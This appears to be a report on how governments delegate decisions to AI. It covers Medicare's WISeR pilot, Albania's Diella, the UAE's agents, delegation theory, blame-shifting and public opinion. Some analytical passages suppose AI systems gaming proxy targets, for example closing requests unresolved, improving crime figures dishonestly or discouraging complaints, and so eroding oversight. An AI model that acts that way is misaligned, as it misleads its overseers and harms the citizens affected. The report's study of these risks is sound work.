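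CMS designed several safeguards against this. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each review but receives at most one payment per patient for a given procedure, and it loses that payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce a company's pay or end its contract. Safeguards that rely on doctors or patients to persist do little for people who give up early, so the audits matter most for those people.

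The trial has already reduced the amount of treatment patients receive. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other covered services by 19.5 per cent, relative to the levels expected from the comparison states. The researchers could not determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall also does not measure the influence of AI, because a permission rule run entirely by people would probably have reduced treatment too.

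Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*) that the trial was "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the official records. Cohen (2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) finds that they show widespread delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients. According to Hanson, CMS had warned four of the six companies by the end of March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. In Washington state, CMS questioned the pattern of denials. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Most of the failures they describe, such as backlogs, missing letters and a late website, can be explained without a misaligned AI.

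### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had begun as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama promised that it would manage and award all public contracts and free them of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that his government gave no details of human oversight.

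Diella had less legal authority than its title suggested. The decree establishing the post made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, and the opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says the government did not intend to delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

More than a year later, the government was still preparing the system that was supposed to do the procurement work. When Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026, he was ready to start building its electronic platform, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account. Diella is to gather a bidder's records from more than 40 public registers and help draft specifications and evaluate bids, while people continue to make the decisions. Rama also announced a second procurement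 system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

Diella's procurement role is therefore a plan for level 2, perhaps with level 1 checks on the officials who handle tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. If Sula is right, the danger in Albania is that officials keep their power and use a machine to hide how they exercise it, which is a different problem from losing control to AI.

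### The Emirates' AI agents

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger programme, promising to deliver half of its services through AI agents within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). Read literally, his statement describes level 4 or higher.

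Later statements are more cautious. At a workshop for federal officials in August, the official line was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by" AI agents across half of government operations, services and procedures. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists other targets, including training 80,000 employees and halving the time operations take. None of these targets specifies a decision that an agent may take without an official.

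What the target requires depends heavily on its wording. An agency could meet it by giving every permit officer an assistant that drafts letters, or by letting software issue the permits. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company in the Emirates, said 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. He saw trust, governance and accountability as obstacles to autonomous decisions in complex areas.

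Sheikh Mohammed also said in April that speed of adoption would be one measure of performance across government. That pressure might lead departments to hand over decisions too early, but it might also lead them to relabel existing software as an agent. A report that the Emirates had reached 50 per cent would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems were making the decisions.

Government departments are also to build and run their agents on a platform called FedAI. Its public assistant, Mira, is due in March 2027 and will at first cover work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). An assistant that collects documents and passes them to an official would be at level 1 or 2. If the assistant renewed a permit after checking fixed conditions, it would be at level 4 but would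 be more like the German tax software than Christiano's optimiser.

### Ten systems by level

The table places these systems on the scale of delegation, with separate entries for what is only planned.

| System | Level | What it does | Who can overrule it | What it optimises or follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, Britain | 1 | Flags possible matches with a watchlist | The officer on the street | Accuracy in matching faces |
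| Police drones, United States | 1 | Supply video of an emergency | The remote pilot and officers | A route to the address |
| Draft One reports, United States | 2 | Drafts an officer's report | The officer who signs | Likely wording, given the recording |
| Patrol forecasts, United States | 2 | Recommend areas to patrol | Commanders and officers | Accuracy in forecasting recorded crime |
| Sentencing alerts, China | 2 | Warn of unusual sentences | The judge | Consistency with similar cases |
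| WISeR, United States | 2 for refusals | Helps to assess requests for treatment | A clinician, then CMS or an appeal | Medicare's coverage rules, though refusals earn the companies money |
| Visitor-visa sorting, Canada | 4 for one step | Finds routine applicants eligible | The officer who makes the final decision | Rules based partly on past decisions |
| Tax assessments, Germany | 4 | Calculate and issue routine tax bills | An official, after an objection | Tax law |
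| Diella, Albania | 1 now; 2 planned in procurement | Guides users of public services; is to help with tenders | Procurement officials | Not disclosed |
| Mira, Emirates | Planned; level unclear | Is to handle requests for public services | Not specified | Not disclosed, though the strategy stresses speed |

Levels 1 and 2 are the most common among these systems. None is at level 3, where software goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The two at level 4 make only routine decisions, using rules that people set in advance, and neither is known to adjust itself continuously to raise a score.

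No system in the table is at level 5. The Emirates' programme comes closest in its stated scope, which includes strategy, foresight and policy. The government also launched an AI adviser to the cabinet in September 2026 (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Advice to a cabinet is level 1 or 2, even on national policy, unless ministers adopt it without examining it.

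A system that does not learn while in use can still be part of an optimising process. The companies in WISeR know which refusals earned them money and which ones doctors contested, and they can revise their software, staffing and paperwork accordingly. Their managers could do the searching that Christiano expects a machine to do, though more slowly.

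## What pushes an agency to delegate?

Political scientists have studied a similar decision for decades: whether a legislature should settle the details of a policy itself or leave them to officials who know more about the subject. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare this with a firm's choice between making something itself and contracting the work out. Writing detailed laws takes time that members of Congress could spend on getting re-elected. Leaving the details to an agency saves that time, but the agency may then pursue aims that Congress doesn't share. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress delegates until the time saved by delegating more no longer outweighs the added risk that the agency will pursue other aims.

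They therefore expect more delegation on complicated subjects, and more when the president's party also controls Congress, because the president's appointees are then more likely to want what legislators want. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, expect politicians to write more detailed laws the more their goals differ from those of officials. They also expect legislatures with more capacity of their own to delegate less, according to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, an anonymous student summary. Congress usually attaches conditions when it delegates. Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 important American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. On average, 28 per cent of a law's major provisions gave the executive some discretion, but about half of the laws set time limits and slightly more than half required reports.

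For example, Congress is glad to hand airline safety to agencies because the subject is technical, everyone wants fewer accidents, and failures are easy to detect. But it writes tax law in great detail, because members can win support by granting tax breaks. Detailed tax rules also make routine work easier to automate, as Germany has done with simple tax assessments.

These patterns have exceptions. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that in some models, greater uncertainty need not lead to more delegation, and a principal (the party handing over the task) may even prefer an amateur to an expert whose aims differ moderately from its own.

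### Does software share the agency's aims?

Agencies often lack staff and expertise, and software can supply both. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations when setting bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. They found that 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An agency may therefore be right to trust such an algorithm over its own staff, at least about the outcome the algorithm predicts.

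Software only appears to meet the condition about shared aims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI system has no interests of its own, so it doesn't want an easier job or a bigger department. But it can still depart from what its principal wants, because nobody can specify an objective completely and the system may act on information that the principal never sees. For example, a system told to resolve support requests quickly may close them unresolved. A manager could easily mistake the absence of selfish motives for agreement about the goal.

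Congress can use the president's party as a clue to what an agency will do, but a police chief buying software has no such clue and will probably judge it by early results. Those results are a poor guide because a proxy measure and the goal it stands for often improve together at first. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a related pattern, "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use and obscure a growing loss of control.

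Legislators can delegate to agencies they don't fully trust because they can learn about problems with little effort. Epstein and O'Halloran describe "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress waits for the groups affected by an agency's decisions to complain. An agency could supervise software in the same way, but benefit claimants are less organised than airlines, and a system that discourages complaints would undermine this oversight. A lack of complaints would be ambiguous, just as Epstein and O'Halloran note that a lack of visible sanctions from Congress could mean that legislators control an agency perfectly or not at all.

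Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for rules on delegating to AI, because it governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts above them and may stray from their original goals. This law specifies when delegation is allowed, what it can cover and which procedures constrain the agency. Such rules restrain an agency only if it recognises that it is delegating, and GAO's finding on WISeR suggests that CMS may not have recognised this.

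### Backlogs and savings

A backlog can push an agency to delegate even when it has doubts about the delegate. The Los Angeles police let commanders dismiss frivolous complaints because investigations had piled up. Those delegates were people, but software would appeal to an overloaded agency for the same reason. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate that British public services involve about a billion small transactions a year, many of which follow standard rules.

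Staff may also become relatively more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a speculative scenario in which automation makes much of the economy more productive while policing still needs about as many people as before. Police pay would have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so each patrol would cost more. Local governments would then have to pay more or turn to AI.

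Pressure to save money can lead an agency to delegate even when the public loses more than the agency saves. For example, a benefits office with 100,000 cases a year might pay $40 a case for human review and $1 a case for software, so switching to software would save it $3.9 million a year. If the software made 3,000 more errors a year than the staff, and each error cost a citizen $2,000, citizens would lose $6 million a year.

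But citizens bear that $6 million, so it does not appear in the office's budget. Suppose an error costs the office nothing unless it becomes a scandal, and each scandal costs $50,000 in inquiries, legal fees and lost standing. If 2 per cent of the extra errors become scandals, the office expects 60 scandals costing $3 million, and it delegates. At 3 per cent, the expected cost rises to $4.5 million for 90 scandals, so it keeps the human reviewers. The decision switches at 2.6 per cent, although delegating would cost citizens the same $6 million whether the rate is above or below that.

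The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. This software makes only half as many extra errors, so it saves more than its errors cost citizens, but the office rejects it because those errors attract more attention.

| Extra errors | Share that become scandals | Harm to citizens | Cost of scandals to the office | Saving from software | The office's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2% | $6m | $3m | $3.9m | Delegates |
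| 3,000 | 3% | $6m | $4.5m | $3.9m | Keeps human review |
| 1,500 | 6% | $3m | $4.5m | $3.9m | Keeps human review |

An office that reasons like this will be quickest to automate decisions about people who rarely complain or attract journalists' attention. A duty to compensate victims would discourage delegation, even if many errors stayed hidden. If 2 per cent of errors became scandals, the office would stop delegating once it also had to pay full compensation for more than 15 per cent of the errors, because that would add over $900,000 to its costs.

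### Can officials blame the system?

The example assumes that a scandal costs the office just as much when software made the error. Officials may hope to escape some blame by saying the system decided. If this excuse halved the cost of a scandal, 90 scandals would cost $2.25 million, and the office would delegate even at 3 per cent.

Critics have long accused Congress of delegating hard choices so that agencies take the blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites research suggesting that machines could serve the same purpose, because people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

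Bail decisions in Kentucky can be used to test whether officials respond to this kind of protection. Judges there already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025) reasoned in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation should make no difference if judges used the software only for its predictions, but should make them more lenient towards these defendants if it also protected judges from blame.

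Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 per cent compared with those for high-risk defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for this, she finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

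Her explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

The public may still blame officials who follow an algorithm's advice. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave a drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9 per cent more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone. They also blamed the judge about 6 per cent more when the algorithm had recommended prison and the judge had overruled it. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a later sample.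 Following the algorithm did not reduce blame in any sample.

Both studies could be right, because officials act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. They may also worry less about the public than about a superior or a lawyer who can check whether they followed the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct among defendants barely changed. The judges seem to have followed the algorithm more because they feared a visible mistake than because they had come to respect it.

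Not all judges feel this pressure. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in one American state. Judges routinely ignored a tool for predicting reoffending and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. Where nobody checks whether judges follow a recommendation, they may get little protection from following it and face little threat if they ignore it.

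### Demands to act on migration

Leaders who face demands for tougher enforcement may want software that helps them control their own staff. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a tool that assessed the risk of releasing migrants from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) custody. According to *Punishing with Impunity*, the department intended the tool to reduce detention by reserving it for people who might flee or pose a danger. The tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. The Intercept (2020) reported that the option of bond disappeared in 2015.

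In 2017 ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release. The department said it did this to comply with an executive order from President Donald Trump that called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Hausman, in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, finds that releases fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. Officers could still order a release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Albright cautions that the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

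The tool did what ICE's leaders wanted, so this was not a case of misalignment, but it shows one reason software appeals to a leader under political pressure. By changing the tool's list of possible answers, ICE could influence thousands of decisions without persuading each officer. The tool had been introduced to limit detention, and ICE used it to increase detention. It stayed at level 2 throughout, with officers keeping the formal right to disagree.

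### Funders, vendors and criminals

Central governments can also spread a practice through money and training. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has spent three decades funding and training local police to make large numbers of traffic stops, partly in the hope of catching drug traffickers and violent criminals. Heydari (2024), in *The Invisible Driver of Policing*, reports that the programmes trained tens of thousands of officers with almost no public oversight, and doubts that they did much to improve road safety or reduce crime. A government could promote police software in the same way, though these programmes did not involve AI. Targets can have a similar effect. The Emirates, for example, made speed of AI adoption a measure of departments' performance.

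Police forces also adopt new methods for their own reasons. A Police Foundation survey in 1999 covered all American departments with at least 100 officers and a sample of smaller ones. Departments were more likely to have adopted CompStat, a management system, if they said they wanted to reduce serious crime and give managers more control over officers in the field. This is only a correlation, and patrol software is a different kind of tool, but it could appeal to chiefs for the same reasons.

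Vendors give agencies the means to delegate and have their own reasons to encourage it. Ozer and colleagues note that most public-sector algorithms come from private companies, because agencies can rarely afford to hire the engineers. At least 20 American police forces used PredPol, for example. Vendors want their contracts renewed and may use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their products. Wuttke and colleagues argue that governments buying AI often cannot dictate terms to vendors, as standard principal-agent theory assumes they can, because they depend on vendors' standard products and lose the expertise they would need to take the work back.

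Criminals who use AI could add to the pressure by producing more work than human staff can handle. *AI and Leviathan* describes a possible future with intelligent malware, courts that cannot keep up with AI-assisted lawsuits, and regulators with too much activity to track. Some of this work would come from people acting lawfully. If fraudsters and honest applicants together doubled the benefits office's caseload to 200,000, the saving from software and its errors would both double, so the decision would still switch at 2.6 per cent. But if the office had a fixed review budget of $4 million, it could check only half the cases by hand, and the alternative to software would be leaving the other half undecided.

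### The Department of Government Efficiency

All these pressures leave agencies some choice about when to delegate, but political leaders can take that choice away. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation that set out to cut federal spending and modernise government software. Elon Musk was its public leader until he left the government in May.

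DOGE put speed first in its work at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had used a language model to look for contracts that the department could cancel. His program read only the opening pages of each contract, and it valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow his program's recommendations, and the department said that its staff reviewed the results. This was level 2, but the software's real authority depended on how closely the staff checked those results.

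In November 2025 Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, though some of its staff had moved to other government posts. The government continued to use AI after that. The General Services Administration, which runs buildings and purchasing for the government, had given its staff a chatbot in March 2025, and in August it opened a platform called USAi that let other agencies try several companies' models. The federal list of AI uses does not show how many of the additions made in 2025 came from DOGE.

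## Do voters and public opinion hold agencies back?

In a democracy, the leaders who press agencies to automate have to win elections. If voters dislike having machines make decisions about them, leaders may hold back even when delegation would save work and money. But public opinion restrains an agency only if people object to what it is doing and officials lose something by ignoring them.

### What people say they accept

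In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how large a role AI should play in various tasks. Seventy per cent thought it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent said the same about identifying suspects in a crime. Yet 60 per cent opposed giving AI a role in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). Checking benefit claims is part of governing, so at least three in ten Americans accept AI for that task but reject it for governing in general. Perhaps they object to AI setting policy but not to AI helping to enforce it. The poll doesn't show how much authority people would accept, because "a small role" could describe software at level 1 or level 4.

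The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI, and asked separately how beneficial and how worrying each one seemed. More people saw police facial recognition as beneficial (91 per cent) than any other use, and 39 per cent were concerned about it. For software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, 47 per cent thought it beneficial and 59 per cent found it worrying. Two years earlier 44 per cent had found it worrying, though the two samples are not strictly comparable.

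Only 18 per cent of respondents had heard of the benefits software before the survey, compared with 90 per cent for police facial recognition. A benefits office can therefore adopt a technology that most people have never heard of but would worry about if they knew it existed.

The averages also don't show differences between groups. Among Black respondents, 57 per cent were concerned about police facial recognition, and 66 per cent worried about false accusations, compared with 54 per cent of the general public. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, so their figures could be off by about seven percentage points either way.

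In January 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, asked 3,920 people there whether they would "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Sixty-four per cent supported it and 11 per cent opposed it, according to *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Support was 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely. Among people who did not trust the police at all, 30 per cent supported it and only 39 per cent opposed it.

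The Home Office told respondents that an officer reviews each match, so they were judging live facial recognition at level 1. Eight per cent thought it was never acceptable for finding suspects. When asked about particular crimes, however, more than half of this group accepted it for murder, and only 30 per cent of the group, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the whole sample, still rejected it for every offence. Ministers had little reason to fear voters over this technology, and in January 2026 the government announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50.

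### What changes people's minds

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested how public opinion responds to the circumstances in which police use AI. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they showed each of 4,198 Americans one of eight descriptions of a planned system, and weighted the answers to represent likely voters. The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI. The software either predicted where crime would occur or reviewed cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half the descriptions added that the agency lacked "enough resources and in-house expertise" to use the tool fully. All eight mentioned critics who warned of errors and threats to privacy.

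People trusted the sheriff to use AI responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes and share personal data for the sheriff's system. Average support for the plans was slightly below neutral, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Whether the software watched the public or the police made no difference overall. Republicans leaned towards software that predicts crime and Democrats towards software that checks officers, but strong Democrats supported both uses more than strong Republicans did.

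The admission that an agency was not ready had no detectable effect either. In the FBI's case, it reduced trust by an estimated 0.02 points, and a fall of more than about 0.14 is unlikely given the statistical uncertainty. A sheriff who bought a system that nobody on his staff understood might therefore lose no public support by saying so in advance. But the experiment used a hypothetical plan and a single sentence of warning, and news of an actual failure could affect people more.

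News seems to change minds more than personal experience does. In 2023 researchers hired American workers on an online labour platform to sort short comments, and about 1,500 completed a final survey some days later. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. In both groups, some workers learned they had missed out on a better-paid task. Workers who were told an algorithm had chosen were less satisfied and made less effort, but their views on using algorithms in government did not change, even among those who missed out on the better-paid task.

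The content of the comments did change their views. Compared with workers who sorted comments about fashion, those who sorted mostly favourable predictions about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who sorted mostly unfavourable predictions were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments changed the views of people who were initially sceptical, and unfavourable comments changed the views of those who were initially keen.

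These workers did not represent the whole population, and missing a $2 bonus is much less serious than losing a benefit. Still, the result suggests that people do not easily connect their own bad experience of an algorithm with how governments should use algorithms. Journalists and campaigners therefore play a large part in turning individual harm into political opposition, because someone has to make that connection for people.

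### Judging one person by what others did

Some people would oppose algorithms even if they were accurate. If a bus injures a pedestrian who doesn't see which company it belongs to, and one company runs 90 per cent of the buses in town, that company is probably responsible. But many people feel that a court should not make it pay on this evidence alone, because the evidence concerns how many buses the company runs, not what its driver did that day. An algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is open to the same objection, because it relies on what other people who resemble him did.

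The objection is weaker as an argument against algorithms in particular than it first appears, because human judgments also rely on generalisations. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant has no job and uses drugs is relying on what such people tend to do. Even an eyewitness persuades a court only because people can usually recognise what they have seen. Bail hearings are also about risk, so evidence about similar defendants is hard to avoid. The objection is stronger when a court must decide whether someone committed a particular crime.

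The feeling affects which systems people resist. Before the comment-sorting experiment, the workers were especially opposed to algorithms that would punish people, for example by deciding on parole. They were more open to algorithms that would provide help or make decisions about whole areas, such as where to put street lights. The favourable and unfavourable comments hardly changed their views on parole.

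This pattern offers little protection against the over-optimisation described earlier. A patrol planner that avoids streets where people sell drugs, or software that makes a complaint form longer, changes how a service treats large numbers of people without judging any individual, so nobody has a personal decision to resent.

Many drivers also prefer police officers to speed cameras because an officer can let them off. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson asked his Twitter followers whether officers would use discretion to arrest the people who do more harm, and whether the followers themselves would tend to benefit from that discretion. *Simple Rules of Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that 77 per cent expected to benefit personally, but only 59 per cent expected officers to use discretion well. Twenty-eight per cent expected to gain from discretion that they thought would not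 serve society. Hanson's followers are not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that support for human judgment can be partly selfish.

The essay's author doubts that people want officers to have discretion mainly out of self-interest, and gives several better reasons for it. One is that people who know exactly what a rule forbids will look for harmful things it allows, and an officer with discretion can act on the rule's purpose. Discretion can therefore protect against over-optimisation, whatever people's motives for wanting it. It also gives officers power they can abuse, and influential people are best placed to benefit.

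Drivers are numerous enough to block automated enforcement by voting against it. Houston's voters rejected red-light cameras in a referendum in November 2010, and the city permanently stopped using them the following year. People who want a parole algorithm to be lenient are a much smaller group, and many American states do not let prisoners or parolees vote.

### The exam algorithm

The fastest retreat from an official algorithm came in Britain in August 2020. The pandemic had prevented pupils from sitting exams, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grades and rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then based grades on the ranking and the school's past results. This kept the national pattern of grades close to normal, as ministers wanted, but a brilliant pupil at a school with no recent top grades was unlikely to receive one. For small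 classes, the algorithm relied more on teachers' predictions, which tended to help private schools.

Pupils received their A-level results, which determine university places, on 13 August. Nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils demonstrated in London, and parents, teachers and members of the governing party joined the protest. The harm was easy to see, because each pupil had a written grade and many had lost a university place as a result. Ministers defended the algorithm at first, but on 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped its results and let pupils have the grades their teachers had predicted.

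Officials could reverse the decision so quickly partly because the teachers' grades already existed. If schools had stopped making predictions years before, officials would have had nothing to put in the algorithm's place. The reversal also left some universities with more qualified applicants than places, as the share of A-levels with one of the two top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two in five.

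### Bans on facial recognition

American cities have acted against police technology before it did much visible harm, but some later changed their minds. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Civil-liberties groups led the campaign, mainly by warning of harms the technology might do, such as misidentifying Black residents or tracking protesters. The city's police were not using it at the time, so supervisors could ban it without taking away a tool officers relied on.

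The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition and predictive policing in December 2020, after a summer of protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer in Minneapolis. Local campaigners were also aggrieved that the city's police had worked for years with a program that predicted who might be involved in violence. Many elected officials learned of the program only when journalists reported it in 2018.

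Concern about crime then led both cities to loosen their restrictions. In July 2022, when New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates in the country, its council allowed police to request facial recognition searches in investigations of violent crime. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which the mayor had put on the ballot. It weakened the law that contained the original ban by letting police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the city's supervisors had approved a policy for it.

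Officers also found ways around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police received live alerts from a private network of cameras, although the council had approved only searches in specific investigations. A public vote can quickly change what an agency is allowed to do, but somebody has to check whether officers follow the new rules.

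### Towns that cancelled their Flock contracts

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates, and software that lets police forces search one another's records. This is level 1, since officers decide what to search for and how to use the results. For years towns bought the cameras with little controversy. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had been running searches on behalf of federal immigration officers, and opposition spread.

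Residents and immigrant-rights groups asked councils to end their contracts. Two Chicago suburbs, Oak Park and Evanston, did so in August 2025, and a state audit had by then found that the company had given federal border officers access to Illinois data. Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed in December and Santa Cruz, California, in January 2026. The harm in these towns was visible mainly because the system logged who had searched for what, and journalists and auditors could obtain the logs.

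Opposition did not always succeed. In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's contract with Flock, but the mayor later kept the cameras running under an extension that did not need the council's approval. Most of the thousands of police forces that adopted Flock have kept it.

*Police Tech's PR Problem*, a City Journal opinion piece sympathetic to the technology, argues that a few news stories can turn the public against tools it had barely noticed. It cites a working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, two of the researchers behind the policing experiment, who found that vehicle theft fell by roughly a tenth when agencies adopted Flock. Strong public reactions can stop useful systems as well as harmful ones, and if that estimate is right, towns that cancelled Flock may have given up a real benefit.

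The Flock cases also provide little evidence about whether voters would detect a misaligned system. People objected to how immigration officers used accurate records, and the same objection would apply to paper records. The exam algorithm is a closer parallel because it sacrificed what people wanted from exams to meet its measurable target, a normal pattern of grades.

### Which harms cost officials votes

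In the cases where officials retreated, people could see the harm and trace it to a decision that a named official could reverse. The exam algorithm also harmed pupils across the country, including the children of the governing party's voters. Without these conditions, officials may lose few votes even if a system does as much damage.

An invented example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a faulty system wrongly penalises 5,000 people, and officials will lose the next election if 1,000 people change their vote. The table multiplies the 5,000 by the share who learn that the system was responsible, the share of those people who vote, and the share of those voters who switch because of it.

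| People harmed | Learn the cause | Vote | Switch | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of exam pupils | 90% | 70% | 40% | 1,260 |
| Benefit claimants | 20% | 40% | 40% | 160 |
| Migrants without the vote | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Even if all the claimants learned the cause of the harm, the officials would lose only 800 votes and still win. Claimants and migrants therefore need sympathy from people the system did not harm. They sometimes get it, as when the Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal, but by then families had suffered for years.

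Suspects find it especially hard to win that sympathy. Other voters may assume that the police had a good reason to stop them, and suspects with something to hide have a reason not to complain. Police tactics also burden some groups more than others. About 81 per cent of the people who received summonses in New York City between 2001 and 2013 were Black or Hispanic, according to *Policing's Information Problem*, an article in the Texas Law Review. The article argues that elected officials mostly defer to the police because they trust them, fear the police lobby and lack the information to judge police work.

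Voters lack that information too. In Kansas City in the 1970s, researchers arranged for police to stop routine patrols in one set of areas, double or triple them in another and leave a third unchanged. They found no significant difference in crime and no real change in residents' fear of it. If residents don't notice when patrols stop, they are unlikely to notice that software has sent patrols to the wrong streets. They would probably judge the software by published crime figures, which it may have learned to improve dishonestly. A mayor who campaigns on falling crime would also have a reason to leave the software alone.

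Agencies may not respond even when voters know what they want. *Understanding Demand for Police Alternatives* found in experiments that Americans in both parties wanted to be able to call services other than the police in situations without violence. The researchers met resistance when they approached police with a directory of such services.

Fear of crime can lead the public to push agencies towards delegating to AI. In the Home Office survey, 45 per cent thought live facial recognition was always acceptable in areas with a lot of crime, compared with 14 per cent for areas with little. Residents of high-crime areas would face more scanning under such a policy, but voters elsewhere can support it without being scanned much themselves. The changes in New Orleans and San Francisco fit this pattern, and so does the demand for tougher immigration enforcement that led ICE to stop its software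 from recommending release. In each case, elected leaders could expect more blame for well-publicised crimes or releases than for surveillance errors the public didn't hear about.

### States without competitive elections

Where people can't vote a government out, protest is one of the few ways to show they object. In China, protests may have encouraged authorities to buy surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched reports of local unrest with government contracts and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. New Orleans, by contrast, banned the technology after a summer of protests.

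Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Authorities buy more where they expect trouble, so comparing places that bought a lot with places that bought little could mislead. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but does not depend on police budgets. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. But the unrest data come from news reports, so part of the apparent effect could reflect unreported protests.

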